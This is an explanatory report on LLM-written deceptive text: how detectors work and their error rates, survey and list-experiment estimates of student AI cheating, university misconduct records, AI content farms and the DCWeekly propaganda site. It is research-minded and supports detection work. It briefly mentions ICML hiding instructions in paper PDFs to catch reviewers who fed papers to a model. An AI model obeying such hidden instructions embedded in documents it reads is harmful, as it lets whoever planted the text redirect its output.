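# LLM-Generated Text in Academic Cheating and Deceptive Online Content: How Much There Is and What Detection Can Do

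## What counts as deceptive LLM text, and why detection was the first response

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write new text in response to a prompt. They can produce essays, abstracts, news stories, product reviews and political comments that read much like a person's, in seconds and at very little cost. Much of this text misleads nobody, but some misleads readers about who wrote it, as when a student hands in an essay that a model wrote or one operator posts as several hundred concerned citizens. This became a public problem after OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Many schools and universities first responded with detectors, software that estimates from the wording alone whether an LLM wrote a text.

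### Generated, edited and assisted text

The label "AI text" covers quite different cases. In AI-generated text, the wording comes wholly or mostly from an LLM. In AI-edited text, an LLM has reworked a person's draft, doing anything from fixing commas to recasting every sentence. In AI-assisted text, the writer asked a model to explain a theorem or criticise an argument, for example, but wrote every word alone. The best ideas in assisted text may come from the model without the wording showing it.

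Editing is a matter of degree. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measure it with an edit ratio, which is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the human draft into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer of the two. Untouched human text scores 0, and they assign fully generated text a 1. *MixDetect* (2026) treats the amount of editing as the product of two quantities, how much of the text the model touched and how heavily it changed those parts. A light polish of a whole essay can then score the same as two rewritten paragraphs in an otherwise untouched one, though a teacher would probably want to know which it was.

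Shan and colleagues found that edited text and generated text differ from human text in different ways. They compared about 45,000 human and generated documents with 273,420 edited ones on 14 measurable features of style. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text, by about two standard deviations, and spread its use of words more evenly. Edited text was only slightly more varied than human text, and its use of words was less even. Simple classifiers built on these features separated generated from human text with over 90% accuracy for seven of the eight models (79% for the eighth), but did much worse at telling edited text from human text. All eight were freely downloadable models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact profile may not carry over to newer ones, but it is probably still true that a detector that works on generated text may miss most edited text.

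### When it is deceptive

Use of an LLM is deceptive when someone presents the text in a way that misleads readers about who wrote it, whose opinion it expresses or whether it is true. A novelist who says in the preface that an LLM drafted one of the chapters is not deceiving readers. People can also deceive readers without an LLM, for example when a restaurant owner writes fake customer reviews by hand.

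Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, formally separate how a text was produced from whether that is acceptable. A text's genesis, in their terms, is the record of which words came from a person, a model or a mixture of the two, and they treat it as fact. Whether that genesis is acceptable depends on a standard that somebody has to choose. For example, if a rule labels a document as AI text once the model's share of the words reaches a threshold, an essay with 40% of its words from a model is AI text at a threshold of 30% and human text at 50%. Better detectors cannot determine which threshold is right. Dycke and colleagues collected more than 350 texts from 99 people, logged the prompts and edits behind them, and ran detectors on the texts. The detectors often did well under particular definitions of AI text but not across different definitions.

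In peer review, where researchers judge each other's papers before publication, the same LLM-polished paragraph can be allowed under one policy and prohibited under another. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, had two such policies in 2026. Reviewers under Policy A could not use an LLM at all. Those under Policy B could use one to understand the paper and polish their review, but not to ask about the paper's strengths and weaknesses or to get an outline. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers found 795 reviews in breach of Policy A, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to it. The organisers identified these reviews using instructions hidden in the PDFs, not a general detector. Agarwal and colleagues state that they are not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

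Policy B is also hard to enforce with a detector because it lets reviewers polish their writing with an LLM but forbids them from borrowing the model's opinion of the paper. Even a perfect detector of LLM wording would flag a reviewer who followed the rule and used the model only for polishing, and miss one who broke it by restating the model's opinion in their own words. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that ICLR, another conference, requires authors and reviewers to disclose LLM use and treats false claims and invented references as violations whether or not an LLM was involved.

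### The settings

Coursework created much of the early demand for detectors. In *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) classify cheating on coursework with LLMs as "unauthorised content generation", meaning the production of work for academic credit with unapproved or undeclared help, human or technological. The definition also covers essays bought from ghostwriters, which researchers had studied for almost two decades, but it excludes declared and authorised use of an LLM. Authorship matters in scholarly papers too, but results or references that a model made up and nobody checked may do more harm.

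Online, readers seldom know who wrote a text and usually have no agreed rule to appeal to. Automation alone is a poor sign of deceit. The Washington Post used a system called Heliograf to write up local sports results and governors' races well before ChatGPT, and few people would call an accurate match report deceptive. A false article can mislead readers whether a person or a machine wrote it. With propaganda, the fear is that a model lets a small group produce persuasive material in bulk. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment at the Middlebury Institute, where researchers trained OpenAI's model GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it picked up the ideology of each fairly quickly.

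Fake reviews and public comments deceive in a simpler way, because a review or comment is useful only if it gives the view of a real customer or citizen. This kind of deception also predates good LLMs. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) cites the use of a simple text generator to write fake comments against net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

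### Two families of detector

An LLM writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and picking from the more likely ones. The first family of detectors runs a text through a model and measures how predictable the words are. GLTR, a tool by Gehrmann and colleagues, colours each word by its rank among the model's guesses: green for the top ten, yellow for the top hundred, red for the top thousand and purple for the rest. Text from GPT-2 came out mostly green and yellow. Human writers used words outside the model's top hundred guesses 2.41 times as often. This predictability is compatible with the varied vocabulary that Shan and colleagues found, because a text can use many different words that are each predictable in context. Gehrmann and colleagues said explicitly that they were looking for a statistical signature, not misinformation.

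Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, refined the idea by asking whether a passage sits at a local peak of probability. Their method blanks out short spans of the passage, up to 15% of the words, and has a second model fill the gaps. It does this about a hundred times, then computes

d = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

where x is the passage, the x′ are the altered copies, and p is the probability that the suspected model assigns. If that model wrote the passage, most small changes make it less probable, and d is large. With human text the changes go either way, and d stays near zero. On fake news articles from a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT scored 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier method of its type. The score is the chance that a random machine-written text ranks above a random human-written one, so 0.5 is guessing.

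Methods like these need no training examples, but they do need a model's probabilities. ChatGPT did not expose these, so a user has to score the text with another model. Emi and Spero (2024) point out in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that these methods also fail on human documents that were in the model's training data, such as the Declaration of Independence. They also rarely detect AI editing. On one test set in *SnapJudge* (2026), two well-known detectors of this kind caught under 3% of AI-edited passages.

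The second family learns from labelled examples. Developers collect texts by people and texts by models, and train a neural network to tell them apart without specifying what it should look for. Emi and Spero describe how they did this for Pangram, a commercial detector. They started with a pool of about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, when there was little LLM text. They had LLMs write "mirrors" of the human training texts, with similar content, so that the network could not rely on differences in topic. They then ran the partly trained network on the human pool, collected the texts it wrongly flagged as LLM-written, had LLMs write mirrors of those too, and trained the network again.

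Classifiers can fail on text that differs from their training data. Solaiman and colleagues trained one on GPT-2 output in which each word was chosen from the model's forty most likely next words. It was about 99% accurate on such text, but only about 50% accurate, no better than chance, on GPT-2 output without that limit. The review of methods in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) similarly concludes that classifiers in general do exceptionally well when the test texts closely match the training texts.

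### What the error rates mean

Both kinds of detector give each text a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which a text is flagged. A lower threshold catches more LLM text but also wrongly flags more human-written text. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of which were written by an LLM. The error rates below come from OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), which announced a free detector. In OpenAI's own tests, the detector flagged 26% of LLM-written texts and 9% of human-written ones.

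| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-written | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| Human-written | 81 | 819 | 900 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of LLM-written texts that the detector flags, here 26%. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, 81 out of 900 or 9%, and specificity is the share that it correctly passes, 91%. Prevalence is the share of all the texts that are LLM-written, 10%. The predictive value, which matters most to an accused student, is the chance that a flagged essay really is LLM-written. Here it is 26 out of 107, or about 24%, so humans wrote about three in four of the flagged essays.

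Predictive value depends on prevalence as well as on the detector:

predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If an LLM had written half of the essays, 74% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Emi and Spero apply this reasoning to a competitor's detector, whose false positive rate they measured at 9.24%. They argue that most of the documents it flags will be human-written, because people write the great majority of documents in most applications. Overall accuracy can completely hide this problem. The detector in the table classifies 845 of 1,000 essays correctly, while a detector that never flagged anything would classify 900 correctly.

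A detector too weak to judge one student can still measure a large collection well. This one flags 10.7% of the essays, and it would flag 9% if every essay were human. Dividing the 1.7-point difference by the 17-point gap between the rates at which it flags LLM-written essays (26%) and human essays (9%) gives 10%, the true prevalence. This works only if those rates hold for these particular essays, which is far from certain.

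### From GPT-2 to Turnitin

The argument over detection began before most people had heard of LLMs. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest version, because it feared people would use the larger ones for fake news, email impersonation and abuse on social media. It released the largest nine months later, along with the code for a detector that was about 95% accurate when half of the test texts came from GPT-2. By then, Solaiman and colleagues had found people discussing misuse on public forums, but no direct misuse there. They wrote that, in the limit, generated text would match human text and detection methods based on content would not be enough. They expected platforms to keep relying on metadata, such as how long a text took to write or how many accounts share an internet address, little of which is available to a teacher who has only the finished essay.

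ChatGPT passed 100 million users within two months of its launch. Some institutions banned it and some blocked it on their networks, which Weber-Wulff and colleagues call a symbolic measure because students could get around the block with a virtual private network. Bans also had to be enforced, and universities already had a tool that seemed suitable. For more than two decades, they had used text-matching software to detect plagiarism. It compares a submission with stored sources and shows the matching passages. The software makes mistakes, but a teacher can check a match by opening the alleged source.

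An LLM chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time, and its text is usually not copied from a source that a teacher could find. In one experiment that Weber-Wulff and colleagues describe, a plagiarism checker rated nearly all of fifty ChatGPT abstracts as completely original. Teachers could use a detector instead, but it gives a probability that neither they nor their students can check against anything.

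Turnitin (2023), the leading seller of plagiarism software, announced in February that its detector identified 97% of ChatGPT and GPT-3 writing in the laboratory, with a false positive rate under 1%. The Times Higher Education headline *Turnitin announces AI detector with ‘97 per cent accuracy’* misreported the detector's sensitivity, the share of LLM-written text it catches, as its accuracy. If these rates hold, the detector would flag 97 of the 100 LLM-written essays in the 1,000 above, and at most nine of the others. If only ten of the 1,000 were LLM-written, it could flag about ten human-written essays along with nearly all of those ten.

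On April 4 Turnitin turned on the detector in its existing products, making it available to over 10,700 institutions and more than 2.1 million educators with no extra steps. Its chief executive, Chris Caren, said educators had called accurate detection their "first priority right now". Baylor University's *AI Detection Added to Turnitin* (2023) told staff that Turnitin was activating the feature immediately in response to a perceived rise in AI-generated assignments. Instructors and administrators, but not students, would see the results.

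OpenAI had released its own new detector on January 31, with a warning not to use it as the main basis for a decision. Its 26% sensitivity was far below the 95% accuracy reported in 2019, but the 2019 figure came from long samples by one known model. The new detector had to handle text from many providers' models, and OpenAI had set its threshold high to avoid flagging human writers. It still flagged about one human text in eleven. On July 20, 2023, OpenAI withdrew the detector because of its "low rate of accuracy" and said it was researching better ways to establish a text's provenance. Provenance methods include watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a provider builds into a model's choice of words.

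## What students and researchers admit, and what universities record

The simplest way to find out how many students hand in LLM text as their own is to ask them. Surveys can reach students whom no detector has flagged, but the results depend on how honest students are and how they understand the question. Disciplinary records don't depend on students' honesty in the same way, but they include only cases that somebody noticed and proved. In the 2023–24 academic year, the share of British students who admitted to cheating with AI was more than ten times the share whom universities caught.

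### Direct questions

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, has published a survey of undergraduates' AI use every year since 2024. The third, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), covers 1,054 full-time undergraduates polled in December 2025. Of these, 95% used AI for something, and 94% had used generative AI to prepare assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. Many teachers would accept the most common uses, which were asking an AI assistant to explain a concept (61%) and using AI to summarise an article (49%). A quarter had put AI-generated text into assessed work after editing it, but only 12% had put it in directly, up from 3% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

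Neither the 94% nor the 12% measures how many students cheated. Stephenson and Armstrong asked what students had "ever done", not whether their course allowed it, and they note that universities encourage or even require many students to use AI in assessments. About 15% of the students thought it acceptable to include AI-generated text directly. But even a student who only asked a chatbot for an essay plan may have broken the rules if the course banned all use of AI.

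The rise from 3% to 12% is too large to be chance, because the sampling error on a figure of 12% in a sample of this size is about two percentage points either way. But when students are asked whether they have ever done something, the figure can rise even if no more of them do it each year, because each new group of respondents has had longer to try it.

Other surveys find much less use. Almost a third of the students in a study covered by Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reported no use of AI in their studies, and most denied using it where it was forbidden. Differences in the questions may explain some of the gap. HEPI's respondents chose from a list of nine activities, including searching the internet with AI, which students might well tick even if they would answer no to "do you use AI?" Students' denials are also weak evidence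 that they didn't use AI where it was forbidden.

Researchers at Stanford Graduate School of Education reported early on that AI was not increasing how often American high school students cheated, but warned that this could change as students got used to the technology. AI cheating could still have been common, because students who once copied a friend's homework may have switched to using a chatbot. The finding is also too old to show whether AI is increasing cheating in 2026, given how fast use has grown among British undergraduates since then.

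Teachers' impressions are a poor substitute for asking students. For *On Perception of Prevalence of Cheating and Usage of Generative AI*, Denkin (2024) surveyed teachers in the information technology department at Uppsala University in Sweden. They generally did not think cheating was very common but strongly believed it was increasing, and the university's statistics on cheating investigations from 2004 to 2023 were consistent with their views. However, many of those investigations probably began with a teacher's report, which would make the statistics weaker confirmation than they appear. A November 2026 pressetext news item, *Studenten nutzen KI nur selten zum Betrügen*, reports that researchers at the universities of Manchester and the Basque Country found that many lecturers greatly overestimate how intensively their students use AI.

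### How a list experiment works

Students have a reason to lie about cheating, even in a survey that promises anonymity. A list experiment weakens that reason because no respondent has to answer the sensitive question on its own.

Researchers split the respondents at random into two groups. People in the control group see a list of harmless statements, such as "winter is my favourite season", and report only how many are true of them, without saying which. People in the treatment group see the same list with one more statement, that they have used AI to cheat. If someone in the treatment group answers "three", that could mean three harmless statements, or two and the cheating, and the researchers cannot tell which. Since chance alone decided who went into which group, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to both averages. The difference between the averages then estimates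 how many people counted the extra statement:

estimated share who cheated = average count with the cheating statement − average count without it

Suppose the control group averages 2.60 and the treatment group 2.82. The difference is 0.22, so an estimated 22% of respondents cheated.

The drawback is that the estimate is very noisy. People differ a lot in how many harmless statements are true of them, and all of that variation ends up in the result. If each group has 300 people and the counts have a standard deviation of 1.1, the 95% margin of error is

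1.96 × 1.1 × √(1/300 + 1/300) ≈ 0.18

or 18 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be anything from 4% to 40%. If the researchers had asked all 600 people directly and 22% had said yes, the margin would have been about three points. So the choice is between a precise answer that may be dishonest and a vague one that is probably more honest. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

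Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, write that the method assumes that researchers assign people at random, that respondents count truthfully, and that adding the sensitive statement does not change how they respond to the harmless ones. The second assumption is most likely to fail when a person's true count is zero or the maximum. If there are four harmless statements and one about cheating, a person whose true count is five may say "four" because "five" would reveal the cheating. Nguyen and Goto included one harmless statement that they expected most students to reject and another that they expected most to accept, so that few people would have a count of zero or the maximum.

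### What list experiments have found

Nguyen and Goto ran their experiment over four days in May 2023 at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam, about six months after ChatGPT's launch. They received 1,386 valid responses from students in education, medicine, engineering and information technology. The harmless statements were about student life, such as having received a top mark or planning to take a summer course. Students in the control group said that an average of 1.821 statements were true of them. The average was 2.058 in a second group, whose list also included having cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT. The difference gives an estimated 23.7% of students who had cheated this way, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 37%. Nguyen and Goto then asked the control group directly, and 9.6% said yes.

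A third group's list included a statement about intending to cheat with ChatGPT in future, and the two methods gave similar results, 21.6% indirectly and 22.5% directly. Oddly, more than twice as many students openly planned to cheat as openly admitted having cheated (9.6%). One plausible explanation is that the university could punish past cheating, with penalties up to expulsion, but not a plan. If so, this supports the idea that the 9.6% is too low because students were hiding past cheating.

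The breakdowns by type of student are much less trustworthy. Nguyen and Goto report that 30.1% of men in their first two years had cheated, 40.1 points more than women in those years, which implies that minus 10% of the women had cheated. They fairly describe this as no proof of cheating among those women, but an impossible estimate is a sign that the groups were too small. Their advice that universities should manage male students more strictly goes well beyond what these numbers can support.

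In August 2024, Newton repeated the design in Britain (*How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, 2025). He recruited undergraduates in their second year or above through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys anonymously. The control group saw six harmless statements, and the treatment group saw the same six plus one about having cheated with AI tools on any university assessment in the past year. He gave the treatment group a single option for "0 or 7", because either answer alone would have revealed whether the person admitted cheating. From 616 people in the control group and 640 in the treatment group, he estimated that 21.9% had cheated. The standard error was 6.48 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 9% to 35%.

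When asked directly, 8.9% said they had used the tools to cheat. The indirect estimate is 13 points higher, but the lower end of its interval is about the same as the direct figure, so the gap is only just large enough to rule out chance. The 14-point gap in Vietnam is also only just large enough. The two studies are more convincing together than either is alone, because they found nearly the same gap in such different places.

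Newton takes the gap to mean that students did not trust the promise of anonymity, but his data suggest another explanation. The direct question had three answers. Of 733 people, 65 said yes and 69 chose "I used them, but I don't know if it was cheating". People given the list could only count the statement or leave it out. If most of the unsure people in that group counted it, the figure would reach about 18% even if nobody had concealed anything. This could account for most of the British gap. It works less well for Vietnam, where the direct question also allowed only yes or no.

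The list format can also confuse people. In Newton's pilot, one list had five absurd statements and one true one, "I am a living human being", which was fifth. The right answer was one, the number of true statements, but many people entered five, the true statement's position. Newton reworded the instructions, added an example and left the pilot out of the list experiment. His sample also had too few young students, with 23.5% aged 20 or under, compared with 51.5% of the population he was studying. Adjusting for age raised the figure from direct questioning only from 8.9% to 9.2%.

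Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues published the largest study in *Science* in May 2026, using responses from more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities. Chirikov told Berkeley's Maya Kapoor in an interview that his team, too, had used an indirect method. About two-thirds of the students used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users, or at least 6% of all the students, had cheated with it. The share was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov does not know whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more.

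This table puts the three studies side by side, with 95% intervals in brackets where the standard errors allow them.

| Study population | Data from | Asked directly | Asked indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents, one Vietnamese university | May 2023 | 9.6% | 23.7% (10–37%) |
| All respondents, UK | August 2024 | 8.9% | 21.9% (9–35%) |
| AI users only, UK | August 2024 | 11.0% | 26.4% (12–41%) |
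| AI users only, 20 US universities | Spring 2024 | – | at least 9% |

The American figure for AI users is about a third of the British one, and at least part of the difference comes from what the researchers asked. Newton let students decide what counted as cheating. The American researchers asked whether students had submitted AI-generated content as their own work, knowing that it might not be allowed, according to Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell in Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026). That wording leaves out students who used a chatbot to answer multiple-choice questions. Chan and Brownell suspect that this is why only 5% of biology students in the study had cheated by this measure, since large biology courses rely heavily on questions with one correct answer. The narrower question is better for estimating deceptive text because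 it leaves out cheating that involves no prose.

Chan and Brownell also object that the data were two years old when the paper came out. In September 2024, after the survey, models that reason step by step made many supposedly AI-proof tasks much more vulnerable. Chirikov himself told Kapoor that the survey feels like it comes "from a past life already". If the HEPI figures are any guide, the American share is probably higher now, but none of these studies includes a list experiment with data from 2025 or 2026 that could confirm it.

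This evidence does not suggest that nearly everyone cheats. More than 90% of Newton's respondents had to write essays or similar coursework, which made up 57.5% of their degree on average, so almost all of them had the opportunity to cheat. Even at the top of his interval, about two-thirds said that they had not cheated. Still, Newton calculates that his lowest estimate would mean that about 100,000 British undergraduates beyond their first year had cheated.

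### What universities record

The most complete British count comes from the Guardian, which sent freedom-of-information requests to 155 universities. According to NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025), 131 replied. They had confirmed nearly 7,000 cases of AI cheating in 2023–24, or 5.1 for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. DESIblitz, a British online magazine, reported early figures from the same investigation of about 7.5 per 1,000 for 2024–25. Cases of traditional plagiarism fell sharply over the same period. This is consistent with some students switching from copying to chatbots, so the rise in AI cases may overstate the rise in total cheating.

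Universities in the Russell Group, an association of 24 large research universities, penalised more than 2,000 undergraduates for misusing generative AI in 2024–25, compared with around 700 the year before, according to DESIblitz. A few universities, including Glasgow and Leeds, expelled students. The Boar (2025), a student newspaper at the University of Warwick, reports that universities that kept records investigated an average of 74 students and punished 51 out of more than 20,000 undergraduates, or about 2.5 punished per 1,000.

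The totals combine very different counts from individual universities. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Misconduct linked to the use of AI on the rise* (2024) reports that Queen Mary University of London investigated 89 cases in 2023–24 and imposed penalties in all of them, up from ten investigations and nine penalties a year earlier. Imperial College London proved two cases in the same year. The University of Glasgow had 130 suspected cases and Queen's University Belfast had none, according to Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024). These gaps probably have more to do with how hard each university looks for cases and where it records them than with differences in student behaviour.

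Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* lists 14 allegations in 2024–25, eight of them in medicine. The university found 12 proven. Penalties included an informal reprimand for one student, a zero for the module that would stand even if the work was resubmitted for five, a zero for the whole academic year for three, and expulsion for one. Because penalties can be this severe, a marker who is only fairly sure that a student cheated may well hesitate to report it.

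### Why so few cases reach the records

Newton's direct question covered the twelve months to August 2024, almost the same period as the Guardian's count for 2023–24. About 89 per 1,000 of his respondents admitted to cheating, while universities recorded 5.1 proven cases per 1,000 students. Newton left out first-year students and postgraduates, but that can't explain a seventeenfold gap. The indirect estimate is higher still, at 219 per 1,000.

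A case has to get through several stages before it is counted, and modest losses at each stage can add up to a large undercount. Suppose, using invented rates, that markers notice a quarter of offences and formally report two in five of those, that panels uphold three-quarters of the reports, and that the university's central office records three-quarters of the upheld cases as AI misuse. None of these rates is absurdly low. Of the 89 students who cheated, markers would notice 22 and report nine, panels would find seven guilty, and the central office would record five.

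Most cheating that goes unrecorded is probably missed or dropped before it reaches a misconduct panel. Where universities publish outcomes, panels seem to uphold most of the cases they hear (12 of 14 at Imperial and all 89 at Queen Mary), partly because staff refer only the cases they think they can win. Rebekah Fitzsimmons, who chairs a committee on AI at Carnegie Mellon University's Heinz College, told Fortune (2025) that AI use is hard to spot and even harder to prove. Newton cites research in which markers who suspected AI text were not confident enough to start a misconduct investigation. Students can also make suspicion less likely by using several chatbots or asking for text in their own style.

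Universities also miss some cases because of how they keep records. DESIblitz reports that 27% of the universities in the Guardian's count did not record AI misuse as a separate category, so some of their cases may be filed under plagiarism or contract cheating. Others leave record-keeping to departments. The University of East Anglia declined a request for its figures because finding and assembling them would take more than 18 hours of staff time, the legal limit for such requests (*FOI_25-148 Academic misconduct and misuse of artificial intelligence*). When a university adds a category for AI misuse, its recorded cases will also rise steeply from almost nothing, even if its students' behaviour has not changed.

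University records also depend on confessions. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), based on the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities, describes a system that relies increasingly on declarations, admissions and vivas, in which students answer questions about their work in person. If so, the records may overrepresent students who confessed or did badly under questioning, and a confident student who denies everything is more likely to stay out of them. Universities have also punished students who wrote their own work, so some recorded cases are wrong.

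A count can be more accurate when detection does not depend on suspicion. ICML, for example, hid instructions in papers that could catch any reviewer who gave the file to a model. These reviewers had explicitly accepted a clear rule, so their cases are also better evidence of broken promises than most student cases. The method would still miss reviewers who never gave the file to a model, such as one who pasted in only their own notes for rewriting.

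### What students count as cheating

About 85% of Newton's respondents agreed that they knew their university's rules on AI in assessments, but the answers of those who described what they had done suggest that many were overconfident. One student with dyslexia had used AI to turn research notes into first drafts, then edited them heavily, and called this cheating "by technicality". Another student had ChatGPT write an essay plan and said it was not cheating. A third asked a chatbot questions when stuck, to be sure of getting the answer right, and counted that as cheating.

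Newton sorted 178 such comments by what the students had used AI for. The largest group, 44, described planning and generating ideas, and another 26 described getting explanations or summaries. Only 29 described having AI write the main content of the work. These counts don't show how common each use was among cheats, because 67 of the comments came from students who said they had not cheated and 50 from students who were unsure. Still, they make it risky to read "22% cheated" as "22% handed in an essay written by an LLM", and some of the 22% had probably done nothing their university would punish.

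Chirikov told Kapoor that AI policies in American universities range from allowing it throughout a course, even in exams, to banning it, sometimes for the same student in the same term. Editing tools now offer to rewrite a whole piece with one click. In the HEPI survey, about as many students agreed as disagreed that their institution encouraged them to use AI, and 42% said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use it. No more than two-thirds of students found any single use on Stephenson and Armstrong's list acceptable, even having AI explain a concept.

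This uncertainty affects surveys and records differently, because students answer surveys using their own idea of cheating, while disciplinary panels apply the university's. Fitzsimmons gave Fortune the example of a student still learning English who wrote an assignment in his own language and translated it with DeepL, not realising that the tool also changed his wording. A detector flagged the result. In a survey, he would presumably have said honestly that he had not cheated, but his university could still have recorded a violation. The student with dyslexia, however, who called their own drafting method cheating, might never appear in any record. Fitzsimmons says that AI-related academic violations have risen hugely at Carnegie Mellon and that students often don't realise they have done anything wrong.

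## Documented cases of fake news, propaganda and manipulative comments

Nobody keeps a count of deceptive text online. Most of the evidence consists of cases that journalists, researchers and AI companies have exposed. Like university misconduct records, it includes only what somebody noticed. A well-documented case proves that people use LLMs in a certain way, and often shows exactly how, but it can't show how common the practice is. Universities at least know how many students they have, but nobody knows how many propaganda accounts or paid commenters go undetected.

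### News sites without journalists

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, keeps the best-known list of sites written largely by LLMs. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, puts the total at 3,749 "AI content farms" in 16 languages on June 23, 2026. A listed site must meet four criteria: there is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial part of its content, there is strong evidence that the content is published without significant human oversight, the site looks to an average reader like the work of human journalists, and it doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI. A site can meet all four even if none of its articles are false.

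NewsGuard's count of AI-generated news sites rose from 49 in April 2023 to 1,121 in November 2024, the figure in its *Watch Out*. Some of that growth must come from better searching. For the first count, analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. That method would mostly find sites whose owners had not read their own articles. By March 2026, when NewsGuard (2026) announced a total of 3,006, it was screening sites with Pangram's detector and having analysts remove the false positives. It also said the total was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month, but the next 743 took more than three months, or about 220 a month.

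NewsGuard sells its list to advertisers and Pangram sells the detector, so both gain if the problem looks large. Even so, the count is probably much too low. Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French outlet Next, has found more than 15,000 such sites in French alone, according to *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026). He checks whether the named journalists exist, how many articles each publishes in a day, and whether a site shares an owner or advertising account with others. He doesn't use detectors, because he thinks they produce too many false positives and false negatives.

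Fewer than 300 publishers, mostly individuals or very small firms, launched over three-quarters of the sites on Manach's list. About 100 of these publishers run more than 20 sites each. Most want advertising money, not political influence, and Jordaan reports that two publishers earned more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site. The publishers usually have an LLM translate or paraphrase real journalists' articles, which makes the copying harder to prove.

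GESTE, Médiamétrie and Next's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) estimates the French audience for these sites by combining Manach's list with the internet-use panel run by Médiamétrie, an audience-measurement company. In April 2026, 232 of the sites drew 23 million visitors, nearly 40% of the French population, up from 15.7 million in October 2025. More than 60% of the traffic came from Google and another 17% from Meta.

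Those 232 sites are the successful ones, because the researchers took them from the sites that Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, recommended most often and from those recommended by Microsoft's MSN portal. They make up less than 2% of Manach's list, and the rest may have hardly any readers. A person also counts as a visitor after opening one page in a month, and visitors opened only a third as many pages as visitors to traditional news outlets. These sites reach a great many people briefly, but nobody has measured what those people come to believe.

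Some content farm articles are false. In October 2025, a content farm called News 24 claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of half-time performer. Coca-Cola was not a Super Bowl sponsor. NewsGuard found advertisements for Expedia and AT&T beside the story. Manach describes one operator who published thousands of articles a day, including some with LLM-fabricated claims that supermarkets were selling carcinogenic meat. The operator may not have known or cared that the claims were false.

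Publicity can stop an operation, at least for a while. In September 2026 a company called Brown Brothers Media, which bought struggling news sites and filled them with AI content, halted publication after an investigation by Futurism, as Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites...*

### DCWeekly before and after it adopted an LLM

The most informative propaganda case is the site DCWeekly, which posed as an American news outlet and had fictitious journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that it was part of a Russian influence operation. By then the Clemson researchers had downloaded an almost complete archive of the site. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023, about 94 a day.

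Until September 20 of that year, the operators copied articles word for word from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, often replacing the original outlet's name with their own. After that date, they used an LLM to rewrite the articles. This was evident because they did not remove the notes that the model added to its answers. One article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, and another had a note that the text favoured Republicans and Trump, in line with "the provided context". Other leftover notes showed that the operators also had a model score news stories for importance, presumably to choose which ones to rewrite.

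Because the date of the switch was known, Wack and colleagues could compare the site before and after it. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier part of the earlier period as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the rise.

They also report that the site covered a wider range of topics. To measure this, they fitted a statistical model that describes each article as a mixture of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of each mixture:

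H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. Entropy is zero if an article has only one topic and rises as the mixture becomes more even. The average went from 0.29 to 0.45, which they call almost twice as high, though it is really about 55% higher. It is also an odd measure of a site's range, because it would rise if each article mixed more topics even if the site as a whole covered the same ones as before. The change in sources is better evidence. Before the switch, the operators relied on a few very partisan sites whose slant they could copy. Afterwards they could take a story from Fox News or a Russian-language source and have the model translate it and add the slant.

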